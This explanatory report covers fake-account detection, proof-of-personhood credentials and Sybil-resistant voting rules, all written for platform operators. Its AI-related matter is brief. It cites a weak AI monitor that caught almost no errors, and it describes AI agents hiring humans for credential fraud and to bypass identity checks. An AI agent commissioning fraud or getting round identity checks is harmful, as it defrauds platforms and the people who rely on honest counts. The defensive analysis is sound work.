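| Fake | 2,051 | 513 | 2,564 |
| Genuine | 1,949 | 95,487 | 97,436 |
| Total | 4,000 | 96,000 | 100,000 |

Nearly half of the flagged accounts belong to real people. An operator who deleted every flagged account would lose 1,949 genuine participants and still have 513 fakes. Asking the flagged accounts for more evidence instead could keep many of the genuine ones. The table also helps the operator judge a result already announced. If the winning side led by 5,000 votes, the estimated 2,564 fakes could not have produced that lead even if they had all voted for the winning side.

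The estimate depends heavily on specificity, because genuine accounts greatly outnumber fakes. With the same 4% of accounts flagged, only 1.3% are fake if the true specificity is 97% instead of 98%, and 3.8% are fake if it is 99%. A ten-point error in sensitivity matters much less, since a sensitivity of 70% gives a fake share of 2.9% and a sensitivity of 90% gives 2.3%.

The correction can also make almost no difference. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in add-ons for AI agents, used a detector with 82.5% sensitivity and 94.2% specificity that flagged 26.1% of the add-ons. Correction raised this only to 26.5%, because the missed flaws and false alarms nearly cancelled out. If the same detector had flagged only 4%, the formula would have given a negative number, because 4% is below the detector's 5.8% false-alarm rate.

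The estimated share of fakes is negative whenever the flagged share is below the assumed false-alarm rate. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes that a negative share is impossible, and some researchers replace it with zero. But a clearly negative estimate is a sign that the detector makes fewer false alarms than assumed, so the operator should measure the false-alarm rate again.

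A detector can flag almost nothing even when fakes are common. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI judges that monitor other AI systems handling transactions, describes a batch in which the monitor flagged no errors. Its sensitivity was only about 20%, and no formula can recover the true error rate from a detector that gives no signal. The study also warns against applying sensitivity measured in one unit to another. A detector that finds 80% of fake accounts may find far fewer than 80% of fake comments if the accounts it misses post the most comments.

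### Measuring the detector's errors

To measure sensitivity, an operator needs accounts it knows are fake. It can hire a team to create them as an attacker would, and keep the list from the staff who run the detector. If the detector flags 160 of 200 planted accounts, its sensitivity is about 80%. Chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from 74% to 85%, but in the example above this would move the estimated fake share only between 2.4% and 2.8%. The operator must leave the planted accounts out of the real count.

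An operator who buys fakes does not have to guess how attackers work. A platform can order 1,000 likes for a test post and see how many of the accounts that deliver them its detector flags. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence has assessed commercial manipulation services against the defenses of WhatsApp and Telegram. Operators should buy from several sellers, because results from only one can be misleading. In the Cambridge team's attempts on Facebook, most fake registrations failed with the first vendor, but nearly all succeeded with the second.

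Purchased fakes represent only the attackers who sell to the public. Dek says state-level political actors are hard to see in these markets because they often use their own infrastructure. If their fakes are also better made, a detector tested on purchased accounts will seem more sensitive than it is, and the corrected estimate of the share of fakes will be too low.

Specificity is harder to measure because it requires a large number of people known to be genuine. If an operator tests 500 of them and the detector flags 10, the measured specificity is 98%, but the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 3.6%. In the example, the share of fakes could then be anywhere from 0.5% to 3.8%. Testing 10,000 genuine people would narrow the estimated share of fakes to between 2.2% and 2.9%. Most of the testing budget should therefore go to genuine accounts rather than to planted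 fakes.

When both error rates are uncertain, a simulation can show their combined effect. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an AI model to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar, but measured the model's error rates on only 164 pairs. The study therefore recalculated the corrected share 10,000 times, each time drawing a new random sample of papers and varying the error rates within what chance could have produced. The spread of the results gave a range for the share.

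If the operator measures specificity on a random sample of ordinary accounts and assumes that they are all genuine, the estimated number of fakes will be close to zero however many there are. In the example, the detector would flag 4% of the sample, just as it flags 4% of all accounts. The operator would conclude that its specificity was 96%, and the formula would then give an estimate of zero fakes.

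Ott, Cardie and Hancock (2012), in *Estimating the Prevalence of Deception in Online Review Communities*, ran into this problem when they applied the correction to five-star reviews of Chicago hotels on six websites. They measured sensitivity with 400 fake reviews they bought from online workers for $1 each, and their software recognized about 90% of them. For specificity, they drew 400 reviews at random from each site and treated them as truthful. The simple formula often gave negative results, and they suggested this might be because some of the supposedly truthful reviews were fake.

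Ott and colleagues also used a Bayesian version of the correction. It starts with a range of plausible values for each error rate and for the fake share, rather than fixed error rates, and finds the combinations that best fit what the detector flagged. This kept the estimates between 0% and 100%. It estimated that about 6% of reviews were fake on TripAdvisor, where anyone could post, and about 2% on Hotels.com, which required a booking. They could not verify these levels and placed more weight on the differences between sites.

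Leaving out reviews by people who had posted only one lowered the estimate for TripAdvisor to about 5%, and leaving out second reviews as well lowered it to about 4%. Fakes were therefore more common among new reviewers, which fits the idea that people fake less when it takes more effort. But the researchers removed these reviews after they had been posted, so the fakers had no chance to respond. Once they knew the rule, they could write a few extra reviews from each account.

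An operator can also do without a sample of genuine accounts by investigating a random selection of the flagged accounts. Suppose 51% of them turn out to be fake. Then about 2% of all accounts are fakes that the detector caught, and dividing by its sensitivity of 80% gives a total of about 2.6%, as before. The operator must check each selected account independently of the detector, for example by contacting the person. Silence is hard to interpret, because a real person may ignore the message.

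### Why the error rates drift

The correction assumes that the detector's error rates have not changed since it was last tested. Better AI undermines this assumption by giving attackers more convincing fakes. The Cambridge researchers mention a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI to hold automated conversations. If newer fakes reduced the detector's sensitivity from 80% to 40%, a flagged rate of 4% would mean that 5.3% of accounts were fake. The number of fakes would have doubled with no change in the flagged rate.

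Genuine people change as well. Someone who uses a language model to tidy up a comment may look like a bot to a detector based on writing style. If this lowered specificity from 98% to 96%, all of the flagged accounts could be genuine. A 4% flag rate is compatible with no fakes or with twice as many as before, and the operator needs a new test to find out which is closer to the truth.

That test needs newly made fakes, because a detector can still recognize old ones long after attackers have abandoned them. An operator can keep last year's planted accounts for comparison and add a batch made with current models. If the detector still finds 80% of the old batch but only 40% of the new one, the operator should use the lower figure for recent accounts and correct older accounts separately.

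## Checking that each participant is one real person

An operator who relies on a detector must retest it whenever fakes improve. Another approach is to ask every participant for proof of personhood, which is evidence that they are a real human who has not already enrolled. Several methods can provide this evidence, and each depends on something a person cannot easily have twice.

| Method | What limits a person to one identity | Cost to an honest user | Whom it excludes | Whom a site has to trust |
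|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government document or digital wallet | The state keeps one record per person | Little, for someone who already has the document | People without papers or a suitable phone | The state and whoever checks the document |
| Biometric enrollment | Irises and fingerprints differ between people | A visit to a scanner, and the risk of a leak | People far from a scanner or unwilling to use one | The scanner's maker and the keeper of the scans |
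| Vouching by acquaintances | Members vouch only for people they know | Finding members who will vouch | Newcomers and isolated people | Every member who can vouch |
| Simultaneous gatherings | Nobody can be in two places at once | Travel at a fixed time, repeated at each renewal | People who cannot travel or get away | The organizers of every gathering |
| Repeated human challenges | Human attention is limited | A few seconds in every period | Some people with disabilities | Whoever sets the challenges |

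### What stops a person from enrolling twice

Identity documents are the easiest starting point because the state has already done most of the checking. Many passports contain a chip with data that the issuing country has digitally signed, so software can confirm that the passport is genuine. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, 2024) notes that American ID cards often have to be checked remotely from a photo or video, which an applicant can fake. Even genuine documents do not guarantee uniqueness. A citizen of two countries may hold two passports, so a credential issuer that accepts both needs another way to spot the duplicate.

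Adler and colleagues suggest that a state could give a credential to everyone who has a tax identification number. In the United States, an issuer that asked only for the number would repeat the credit bureaus' mistake, and a fraudster could enroll in a child's place.

A biometric issuer compares each new scan with every scan it already holds. Nearly everyone has irises and fingerprints, so this method can reach people without identity papers, but a false match becomes more likely as more people enroll. Suppose the scans of two different people match by mistake once in a billion comparisons. With 18 million people enrolled, an honest newcomer has about a 1.8% chance of being mistaken for a duplicate. With a billion enrolled, the chance is about 63%. Another drawback is that people can't replace their irises after a leak, as they could a password.

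In a web of trust, members vouch for people they know. The first members usually qualify some other way, such as by showing a document. Adler and colleagues consider vouching strong evidence that a person exists but weaker evidence that they have enrolled only once. Someone could join through coworkers and then again, under another name, through a sports club. Analyzing the pattern of trust links can limit duplicate enrollment but does not eliminate it.

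Simultaneous gatherings, sometimes called pseudonym parties, give each person who attends one token as a credential. They require no documents or scans, and because they all happen at the same moment, they meet Douceur's condition that everyone take the test at once. But a corrupt organizer could report 500 attendees when only 50 came, and honest people have to return whenever their tokens expire. Idena held its simultaneous tests online, so nobody had to travel, but it had only several thousand members in April 2022, according to Adler and colleagues.

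Repeated challenges test for human attention. In the design by Maleki and colleagues, an account stays active only if someone solves a short task for it in every period. An attacker who employs *m* people, each able to solve *τ* tasks per period, can keep at most *mτ* accounts active. The cost of an attack is therefore proportional to the number of accounts, and the attacker must pay it every period.

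That does not limit each person to one account. Suppose a site sets one 15-second task a day, which takes an honest user about an hour and a half a year. A worker could solve 1,920 tasks in an eight-hour shift, so 11 workers could keep 20,000 accounts active. To limit each worker to one or two accounts, the site would have to give everyone the task at the same moment, and honest users would have to be available then.

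Maleki and colleagues tried four kinds of task on 30 people, who solved between 85% and 100% of them in time. Publicly available AI models solved at most 18%. But on some tasks, many of the models' failures were due only to slow responses, and a determined attacker could use faster equipment. Porcelli cites research from 2026 in which challenges were broadly ineffective against seven solving services and six AI agents. Porcelli also cites a study of a solver that recovered within months from each new defense. Some tasks also exclude people with visual, hearing or motor impairments, so a site has to offer them alternatives, and attackers will choose the one that is easiest to automate.

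### How a personhood credential works

With a personhood credential, one issuer checks a person once, and many sites rely on the result without learning who the person is. This way, each site doesn't have to handle passports or iris scans itself. Adler and colleagues' two main requirements are that an issuer gives each person at most one credential and that nobody can trace its use from one site to another, even if the sites and the issuer pool their records. The idea builds on anonymous credentials, which cryptographers first proposed in the 1980s.

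Suppose Maya wants a credential from an issuer that accepts passports. Her phone creates two numbers: a private key that never leaves the phone and a matching public key. The issuer checks her passport, marks its number as used, and adds her public key to a list of valid keys. If she returns with the same passport, the issuer refuses to add another key.

When a site later requires proof of personhood, her phone produces a zero-knowledge proof that she has a private key matching one of the public keys on the list. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so if the list has 18 million keys, the site's operator learns that she is one of 18 million people, but not which one.

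The operator also needs to know whether she has registered before. Her phone therefore calculates a pseudonym for the site, which cryptographers call a nullifier:

pseudonym = *F*(private key, site's name)

*F* is a scrambling function that nobody can feasibly reverse. The proof also shows that she calculated the pseudonym correctly, so she cannot make one up. If she tries to open a second account, the calculation gives the same pseudonym and the site can refuse her. On another site, the calculation gives an unrelated pseudonym, so the two operators cannot tell from the pseudonyms that they have the same visitor. Designers of digital cash used a similar method to catch people who spent one coin twice.

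A site could allow each person three accounts, perhaps so that Maya can keep her work and hobbies apart, and still stop her from opening a fourth. It can also suspend her without knowing her name, and she cannot use the same credential to return under a new account.

*A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) formally defines what a proof-of-personhood system should achieve, including Sybil resistance and unlinkability, and gives efficient constructions that meet those definitions. The constructions combine personhood credentials with relationship credentials, which people issue to one another to record real-world dealings. LF Decentralized Trust's *Proof of Personhood in Action* describes a demonstration of the same combination, in which two open-source programmers meet at an event and sign credentials vouching for each other's work. One then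 presents her personhood credential and her colleague's statement to get contributor access to a project. OpenVTC's *Personhood Credential (PHC)* explains how such a proof can show that both people belong to the same community without revealing their identifiers.

A relationship credential adds evidence about reputation, but uniqueness still depends on whoever issues the personhood credential. Choudhuri and colleagues assume that trusted authorities check uniqueness, so their proofs don't protect against an authority that enrolls people carelessly. In the demonstration's design, companies, universities and communities can all be issuers, and each confirms only that a member is unique within its own group, so a student with a job could hold two credentials.

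### A proposal based on European identity wallets

European Union law requires every member state to offer individuals a free digital identity wallet, an app that holds official credentials. The wallet contains a signed identity record that must be unique within the member state. Porcelli proposes using these records for proof of personhood without changing them or requiring every website to register with the authorities.

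In his design, a token issuer is the only party that communicates with the wallet. Once per period, Maya's wallet shows the issuer that she has a valid identity record and gives it a pseudonym. The issuer then signs a fixed number of tokens, *k*, without seeing them. This is a blind signature, which in simplified form works as follows:

1. Maya's browser picks a random token *m* and a random mask *r*, and sends the issuer *m*·*r*ᵉ, where *e* is a public number.
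2. The issuer raises this to a secret power *d*, chosen so that *d* undoes *e*, and returns *m*ᵈ·*r*.
3. The browser divides by *r*, which leaves *m*ᵈ, the issuer's signature on the token.

All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large public number. The issuer has seen only the masked token, so it cannot recognize the token when Maya spends it. The site checks the signature and refuses any token already spent there.

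The tokens limit how many visitors Maya can appear to be, but do not yet limit her to one. If a site accepts three issuers and each gives her 30 tokens, she can appear as 90 different visitors in one period. The issuers can't set *k* to one, because the same tokens have to cover all her browsing. Current wallets also let her delete her pseudonym and create another, so she could present her identity record again and collect 30 more tokens. Porcelli acknowledges this and says that comments and votes need a pseudonym for each site.

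In the version he considers ideal, the wallet would calculate that pseudonym from Maya's identity record, the site and the period, without a token issuer. A published method can already prove possession of a wallet document in under a second on a phone, but it reveals at least one personal attribute and produces no pseudonyms, and the EU's reference wallet app does not enable it. So the wallets could provide a widely available way to check that each participant is a different person, but they cannot yet support anonymous voting limited to one vote per person.

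### Deployment by late 2026

The European wallets are due by December 2026, and the rules for registering organizations that query them apply from December 24. Porcelli also reports that in April the European Commission urged member states to make a separate age-verification system available by the end of the year. These are legal and political deadlines, so an operator that wants to rely on wallets still needs to know how many of its users have one.

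World ID is the best-known biometric system. Its developer, Tools for Humanity, makes the Orb, a sphere that photographs a person's face and irises to confirm that they are a unique human, as Torpey (2026) explains in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded the project, which launched as Worldcoin and gave its own cryptocurrency to people who agreed to a scan.

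The project announced 6 million signups in July 2024. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) put the number of people at about 17.9 million in April 2026. In July, Eightco (2026), an investor in the project, reported that more than 39 million people had joined the network but that an Orb had verified only a little over 18 million of them, which is fewer than half of the members and about 0.2% of the world's population. An operator who hears that a participant "has World ID" should therefore ask whether an Orb has verified them. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* reports that the app now manages three types of proof, and that only proof of human requires an Orb.

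Companies that accept World ID choose which level to ask for, and so far several have made World ID optional or are still testing it. Tinder offers a badge worldwide to users verified by an Orb, but users can decline to verify, according to Mobile ID World's *World ID Verified-Human Badge Goes Global on Tinder*. DocuSign was testing World ID for digital signatures in April 2026. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Reddit's chief operating officer, Jen Wong, had suggested that some form of proof of human might become inevitable.

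Employers may be the first to make World ID compulsory in practice. World ID for Zoom became generally available to Zoom's business customers in October 2026. It compares the Orb's original image of a participant's face with a live selfie and frames from the video call, then shows a "Human" badge to everyone in the meeting. World offers to install Orbs in clients' offices. Torpey notes that some of the first financial firms lined up to try the service had also bought World's currency, either themselves or through their cryptocurrency arms, so their interest is weak evidence of demand from other firms.

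Regulators have acted repeatedly against biometric enrollment. In May 2024 Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered World to stop scanning, calling its collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive". A year later Kenya's High Court ordered World to delete the biometric data collected there, because it had obtained consent by offering its currency. The Philippines issued a cease-and-desist order in October 2025 on similar grounds. Authorities in Spain, Portugal and Indonesia have also acted against World, though Adler and colleagues note that some of the earlier restrictions were later lifted.

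A biometric issuer becomes useful only when many people have enrolled, but under these rulings, paying them to enroll can invalidate their consent. An employer that puts an Orb in its office could face a similar objection, since staff may not feel free to refuse.

Biometric checks other than iris scans also carry legal risk. Yoti, a digital identity company, withdrew its app from Spain on September 10, 2026, after the data protection authority fined it €950,000 over biometric data. According to *Yoti halts its Digital ID app in Spain* (Rijo, 2026), existing users kept the app but lost updates, and an appeal could restore it to the app stores. A site that accepted only this app could not have admitted new Spanish users, which is a reason to accept more than one issuer.

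### Sold, rented and coerced credentials

A credential shows that a real person enrolled, but that person may let somebody else use it. Idena's members did this on a large scale. Research that Porcelli cites found the network had split into hidden pools. Puppeteers ran most of these pools, and some did not pay the members whose keys they used. In May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least about two-fifths of all accounts.

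AI agents can now recruit the people as well. Porcelli describes a marketplace where agents post paid tasks for human workers, including credential fraud and bypassing identity checks, at a median of $25. If renting a credential cost that much, 20,000 would cost $500,000, compared with $4,000 for the phone-verified accounts in the earlier example. The price could be much lower for a vote that the holders don't care about. Where each person has one vote, renting out a credential means giving up that vote, which is no loss to someone who never intended to use it.

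Issuers can make it harder to sell a credential by having it expire quickly or by periodically checking that the original holder still has it. World's Face Auth does this check by comparing faces on the user's own phone. *BioBind* (2026) describes a separate draft design in which a closed-source face-matching program runs in a protected area of a cloud server, handles the raw images and signs the result. Users of the cloud design must trust software they cannot inspect. Neither design prevents rental, because a holder who is being paid will willingly take the face check.

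Cryptographers have proposed stronger deterrents. In one scheme, a token reveals its owner's identity if someone uses it more than a set number of times in one place. In another, a buyer can steal the seller's secret, which makes selling risky. Porcelli notes that neither is part of an existing standard. The first would not catch someone who rents out a single permitted vote.

Coercion is harder to deter because the holder doesn't gain from it. A relative or employer who watches someone vote can dictate the choice. A site could let people change their votes until the deadline, since the pseudonym shows which earlier vote to replace. A coerced person could then change their vote once they are alone, unless the coercer has kept their phone.

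### Dishonest issuers and forged enrollments

A corrupt issuer could be worse than thousands of renters, because it can issue credentials for nonexistent people at no cost. These credentials pass every cryptographic check, and the privacy protections prevent sites from tracing them back to an enrollment. Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits. In Porcelli's design, sites rely on a shared list of approved issuers, and removing a dishonest issuer makes all its tokens worthless. But someone has to notice that the issuer is dishonest first, and Porcelli leaves open who should maintain the list.

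The choice of cryptography affects how easily anyone would notice invented people. If an issuer publishes its list of valid keys, outsiders can count them and check whether there are too many, such as three million keys for two million adults. Blind-signed tokens leave no public list, so auditors have to inspect the issuer's own records. Either way, a few thousand invented people could go unnoticed among millions of real ones, and that might be enough to change the result of a close vote.

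A single issuer would have great power over who can take part, so Adler and colleagues favor several issuers, each of which gives a person one credential. But someone who enrolls with all of them can count several times. If a site accepts five issuers, 1,000 organized people with five credentials each can outvote 4,000 people with one each. This may be tolerable on a social network, where the aim is to stop anyone from running thousands of accounts. For a binding vote, the operator would need to accept only one issuer or find a way to remove duplicates between them.

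An honest issuer can still be fooled at enrollment. Official American guidance has suggested asking applicants on a live video call to move their heads. This once helped distinguish a live person from a recording, but software can now imitate these movements. The $15 images that OnlyFake sold could also deceive an issuer that accepts photographs of documents. They would fail if the issuer read the passport's chip, because a forger cannot produce the government's digital signature. The chip does not show that the person presenting the passport is its owner, so the issuer has to compare faces too, preferably in person.

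Biometric issuers, by contrast, need to know that their scanners report only scans of real people. World has published the Orb's design, but Adler and colleagues point out that an altered device could still report scans of people who do not exist. *BioBind* addresses the related need to ensure that the scan a system checks for duplicates, the scan it stores and the credential it issues all come from the same capture. Otherwise an insider could scan a new person and give the credential to someone who already had one.

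### Lost credentials and excluded people

When someone loses the phone that holds their credential, the issuer has to choose between protecting privacy and ensuring that each person has only one credential. If the issuer recorded only that Maya's passport had been used, it cannot tell which credential to cancel. Refusing a replacement would lock her out, but granting one might leave her with two working credentials. The replacement would have a new private key and therefore new pseudonyms, so she could vote again or return to a site that had suspended her.

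Short expiry dates limit both harms. If credentials last 30 days, an honest person who loses one waits at most a month for another, and the issuer never needs to know which one is missing. A month is still too long for someone who needs the credential to vote next week. An issuer could replace credentials faster by keeping encrypted recovery information or by giving people backup codes when they enroll. Adler and colleagues also suggest that people use a second issuer in the meantime, which works only if the site accepts that issuer's credentials.

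Deriving the pseudonym from a lasting identity record prevents double voting, because a replacement phone would calculate the same pseudonym. In Porcelli's ideal version, the pseudonym also depends on the period, so a suspended user could return when the next period begins. An operator who wants permanent suspensions would need longer-lived pseudonyms, which let a site build a longer record of each visitor.

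Some people have no credential. About 850 million people worldwide have no official identity document, and 3.3 billion lack a digital identity they can use for online transactions, according to figures that Adler and colleagues cite. European wallets will exclude people who live outside the EU and anyone without a suitable device. Refugees may have lost their papers, and people who move to another country may lose access to the issuer they relied on.

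Excluding real people who lack an accepted document is unfair, and it can also change the result of a count. Suppose 10,000 real people want to comment on a proposal, and an identity check keeps out every fake person but also the 1,000 real people who have no accepted document. If the 9,000 verified people split 4,600 to 4,400 in favor, the count shows a majority for the proposal. If 80% of the excluded people oppose it, including them reverses the result, with 5,200 against and 4,800 in favor.

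Several issuers with different requirements would reach more people, and some sites may be able to make verification optional. But optional verification can become a requirement if readers start to dismiss anyone without a badge. Adler and colleagues also warn that a hostile government could withhold credentials from dissidents, making their genuine comments look less credible than before.

### Surveillance

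Using a well-designed personhood credential reveals much less than showing an ID at every site. In American states that require age checks, one provider serves more than 60% of the sites that verify ages, according to a study that Porcelli cites. The provider often requires face photographs, government IDs and the name of the site the visitor wants to enter. A personhood credential could replace such checks wherever a site needs to confirm only that its visitor is a distinct person.

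However, the credential hides only its own use. Sites can still recognize a visitor by browser settings, email address or internet address, and two sites that see the same address can link Maya's accounts even if her pseudonyms differ. Under Porcelli's design, a state that obtained a token issuer's records would learn who held tokens and how often they collected more, but not where they used them. If someone collected a token seconds before visiting a site, the timing would help connect the collection to the visit, so he has browsers collect tokens in advance.

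States would also gain a new way to silence people. The government could revoke Maya's identity record to stop her from collecting tokens, and once her current ones expired, she would lose access to every site that required them. A dishonest site could also exploit people's unfamiliarity with credentials by asking them to upload a passport, supposedly to renew their credential. Adler and colleagues suggest standard renewal procedures, so that an unusual request would stand out.

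### When a verified person lets software speak

A person can verify an account and then let an AI agent write everything posted from it. With World ID for Zoom, one check keeps an account's badge active for 24 hours by default, and an employer can extend this to 30 days. Even a check at the start of every session would not show whether the person or an agent wrote the messages.

Adler and colleagues accept that credentials cannot prevent this, but argue that limiting each person to one or a few accounts removes most of the benefit of large-scale deception. A fraudster with one agent is less dangerous than one with 10,000. Credentials could also make agents accountable, because a site could suspend the person behind an agent that broke its rules. Porcelli goes further and treats delegation as legitimate, as long as the agent stays within its owner's limits.

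For a vote, this is probably the right policy. If Maya tells an agent how to vote, her vote should count once, just as it would if she had clicked the button herself. The policy works less well when the operator wants independent human judgement, as with a survey or a rating of two AI answers. A verified person who passes every question to a model contributes the model's answers, and a thousand people using the same model may contribute little more information than one. Adler and colleagues suggest watching for signs of automation, such as an account that is active at all hours, but the operator would then be relying again on detectors, which make errors.

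### Dependence on cryptography

Adler and colleagues based their case on AI being unable, in 2024, to pass as a person offline or to break advanced cryptography. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) reported that unreleased models at each company had found weaknesses in some cryptography that the internet now relies on. The companies named no algorithms, so their statement doesn't show whether the weaknesses affect any personhood credential. They saw no immediate threat and said that the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers were unaffected.

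The harm would depend on which part of the credential failed. If attackers could forge an issuer's signatures, they could create as many fake people as they liked until the issuer changed its algorithm and everyone obtained a new credential. If they could reverse the calculation that produces pseudonyms, they could link accounts that people had kept separate, and changing the algorithm later would not protect pseudonyms that sites had already stored. Operators can prepare by asking issuers which algorithms they use and how quickly they could replace them, and by deleting stored pseudonyms once a count is final and the time to challenge it has passed.

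## Scoring and voting rules that limit what fake accounts gain

Some fake people will get past any check, through rented credentials, careless issuers or forged documents. An operator can still limit the harm by choosing a scoring or voting rule under which extra identities gain an attacker little. Maleki and colleagues point out that cheaper identities make an attack cheaper when every identity has the same influence, but not necessarily when influence depends on a resource that the identities must split. That resource can be money, but in many reputation systems it is other participants' trust.

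### Why a copied network earns the same scores

In a reputation system, participants report whom they trust, and software uses the reports to score each participant. PageRank, the method behind Google's original search engine, does this for web pages by giving a page a high score if high-scoring pages link to it.

*Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proves that no symmetric reputation function is Sybil-proof. A function is symmetric if the scores depend only on the pattern of trust, not on who occupies which place in it. It is Sybil-proof if nobody can catch up with a higher-scoring participant by adding identities.

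The proof works by copying the whole network. Suppose 1,000 people on a site rate one another, with Ben in first place and Ann in 600th. Ann creates 1,000 fake accounts, one for each person, and makes them trust one another in the same pattern as the originals. The site now holds two identical networks with no links between them. Nothing in the pattern of trust distinguishes them, so Ann's copy of Ben must score as highly as Ben, and she now shares first place. The argument fails only for functions that give everyone the same score, which are useless for ranking.

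Ann may not need 1,000 accounts, because a stronger version of the theorem, given in Loiseau's *Network Economics* (2016), holds even if an attacker can add only one identity.

### Measuring trust from a chosen starting point

The proof doesn't apply if the operator measures trust outward from an account it knows to be genuine. Ann can copy that account too, but the operator knows which one it started from.

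One way to measure trust outward from a starting point is to treat each trust link as a pipe that carries at most one unit. An account's score is its maximum flow, the most that can reach it from the starting point through all the pipes together. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 fakes that all trust one another, but only two genuine people have each linked to one of them. Those two links are called attack edges, and everything that reaches the fakes must pass through them. No fake can score more than 2, even if the attacker adds another 9,000. To raise that limit, the attacker has to persuade a third genuine person to add a link.

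This protects a ranking of individual accounts but not a vote. If the site scores each fake separately, all 1,000 can score 2, and a poll that weights votes by score would give them 2,000 units of influence. Tran, Min and colleagues, in *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting*, raised this objection to earlier reputation systems and designed SumUp to avoid the problem. SumUp sends all the votes through the network together, and each vote uses up a unit of capacity on every link it crosses, so the 1,000 fakes have to share the capacity of the two attack edges.

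| Rule | Influence of one fake | Influence of 1,000 fakes behind two attack edges |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per account | 1 | 1,000 |
| Votes weighted by each account's own maximum flow | Up to 2 | Up to 2,000 |
| All votes share the links' capacity | 1 | 2 |

Sharing capacity also blocks genuine votes near the starting point. If every link carries one vote, an operator's account with ten friends can collect only ten votes. SumUp therefore gives more capacity to links near the start. A starting account with six tickets and two friends gives each friend three tickets. Each friend keeps one and passes the other two outward, and so on until the tickets run out. A link's capacity is generally one plthe number of tickets passed along it, so distant links still carry one vote, but an attack edge close to the start can carry many more.

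Tran and colleagues tested SumUp on networks from YouTube and Flickr and on an artificial one, adding 100 attack edges to each. It accepted about one bogus vote per attack edge, even when a tenth of genuine users voted. When fewer than 1% voted, it collected more than 90% of the genuine votes. The limit applies to each item separately, so an attacker with 100 edges could cast about 100 bogus votes on every article. When the operator finds that a vote is malicious, SumUp penalizes every link on the path to the voter, and it removes links that are penalized repeatedly. A genuine person can therefore lose a link because of someone further along the path.

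Some methods remain vulnerable even with trusted starting points. Tran and colleagues note that an attacker can still multiply a page's PageRank by up to 1/*ε*, where *ε* is the probability that the calculation returns to a trusted page at each step. If *ε* is 15%, that is nearly sevenfold. Under maximum flow, Ann can overtake Ben by lowering his score. If the trust that reaches Ben passes through her, she can receive it under one name and vouch for him under another that nobody trusts. Loiseau reports that PathRank, which scores people by their shortest path of trust from the start, resists this as well. Anyone who depends on Ann's link already ranks below her.

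Limiting how far trust can spread is a much weaker defense than limiting how much can pass, as flow rules do. Duniter is software for cryptocurrencies whose members certify one another as real people. *Analysis of the Sybil defense of Duniter-based cryptocurrencies* (2025) proves an upper limit on the number of fakes that attackers can create within a given number of steps. If newcomers need five certifications, each member can issue 20, and a group of attackers has 20 left to give, the limit is 5,460 fakes within three steps. In favorable conditions, the attackers could create half that number. The fakes multiply because each new one can certify others. Under a flow rule, the same 20 certifications would carry 20 votes.

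### SybilGuard and SybilRank

*SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) uses trust links in networks without a central operator, where each participant decides which strangers to accept. A link means that two people know each other well, as colleagues or relatives do. Each participant randomly decides in advance which outgoing link will follow each incoming one, and these choices define routes through the network. Routes that enter a genuine participant's account by the same link therefore leave by the same link, so the routes of any number of fakes merge after crossing the same attack edge (a link between a fake and a genuine participant).

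A participant accepts a stranger if their routes cross. In a network of a million people, the routes need about 2,000 steps, and a participant will almost certainly accept no more than 2,000 fakes per attack edge. Ten attack edges could therefore admit 20,000 fakes. According to Tran and colleagues, a successor, SybilLimit, reduced the limit to between 10 and 30 fakes per edge.

*Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, by Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, describes SybilRank, a method for a company that can examine its whole network. Staff verify a few genuine accounts, and the software gives those accounts all the initial trust. In each round, every account divides its trust equally among its friends. The software stops after a small number of rounds, before much trust has crossed the attack edges (friendships between genuine and fake accounts), and ranks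 accounts by trust per friend. In the paper's example of nine accounts, the four fakes hold only 98 of 648 units of trust after four rounds. After more than 50 rounds, every account would have the same trust per friend, making the ranking useless.

Tuenti, then the largest social network in Spain, used SybilRank to rank its 11 million users. About 90% of the 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts were fake, compared with about 5% of the accounts that users reported. The company's 14 reviewers could therefore find 18 times as many fakes in the same time by checking low-ranked accounts instead of reported ones. Tuenti still needed reviewers because no point in the ranking cleanly separated fake accounts from genuine ones.

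### When fake people make real friends

All these methods assume that attack edges are few. Cao and colleagues justified this assumption by citing "the difficulty of soliciting and maintaining reciprocal social relationships", and aimed SybilRank at cheap fakes made in bulk. In their simulations on a sample of 10,000 Facebook users, 5,000 fakes with 1,500 attack edges weakened SybilRank so much that it ranked a genuine account above a fake one only 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

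The assumption that attackers can form few links to real users ("attack edges") was doubtful even before language models. *Íntegro* (Boshmaf, Logothetis and colleagues, 2015) cites a market where connecting an attacker's accounts to 1,000 users cost $26 or less. At $26 per 1,000, an attacker could buy 1,500 attack edges for $39. SumUp would still admit only about one vote per edge, but each vote would cost about 2.6 cents, less than a phone verification.

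Boshmaf and colleagues responded with Íntegro, which predicts which genuine users are likely to accept fake friends and reduces the weight of those users' links. Attackers can easily change how their own accounts behave, but they have little control over how the people they deceive behave. At Tuenti, 95% of the 20,000 accounts that Íntegro ranked lowest were fake, compared with 43% for SybilRank. SybilRank had done far better in an earlier test at the same company. Its result may have fallen because fakes had gained more genuine friends, or because the fakes that were easiest to detect had already been removed.

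*Friend or Faux* (2020) describes another signal, the difference in how people responded to friend requests from fake accounts and from real users. Facebook used it to find new fakes after they had sent only a few requests. That difference will shrink if AI personas become as appealing as real strangers.

In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026), 786 people worked on tasks by text in groups of three, without being told that some teammates were AI agents. Participants identified 32% of the agents as AI but mistook 28% of the humans for AI, a difference consistent with guessing. They trusted supportive agents about as much as they trusted humans. Software could distinguish the two from their conversation, so a platform may still have evidence that its users miss.

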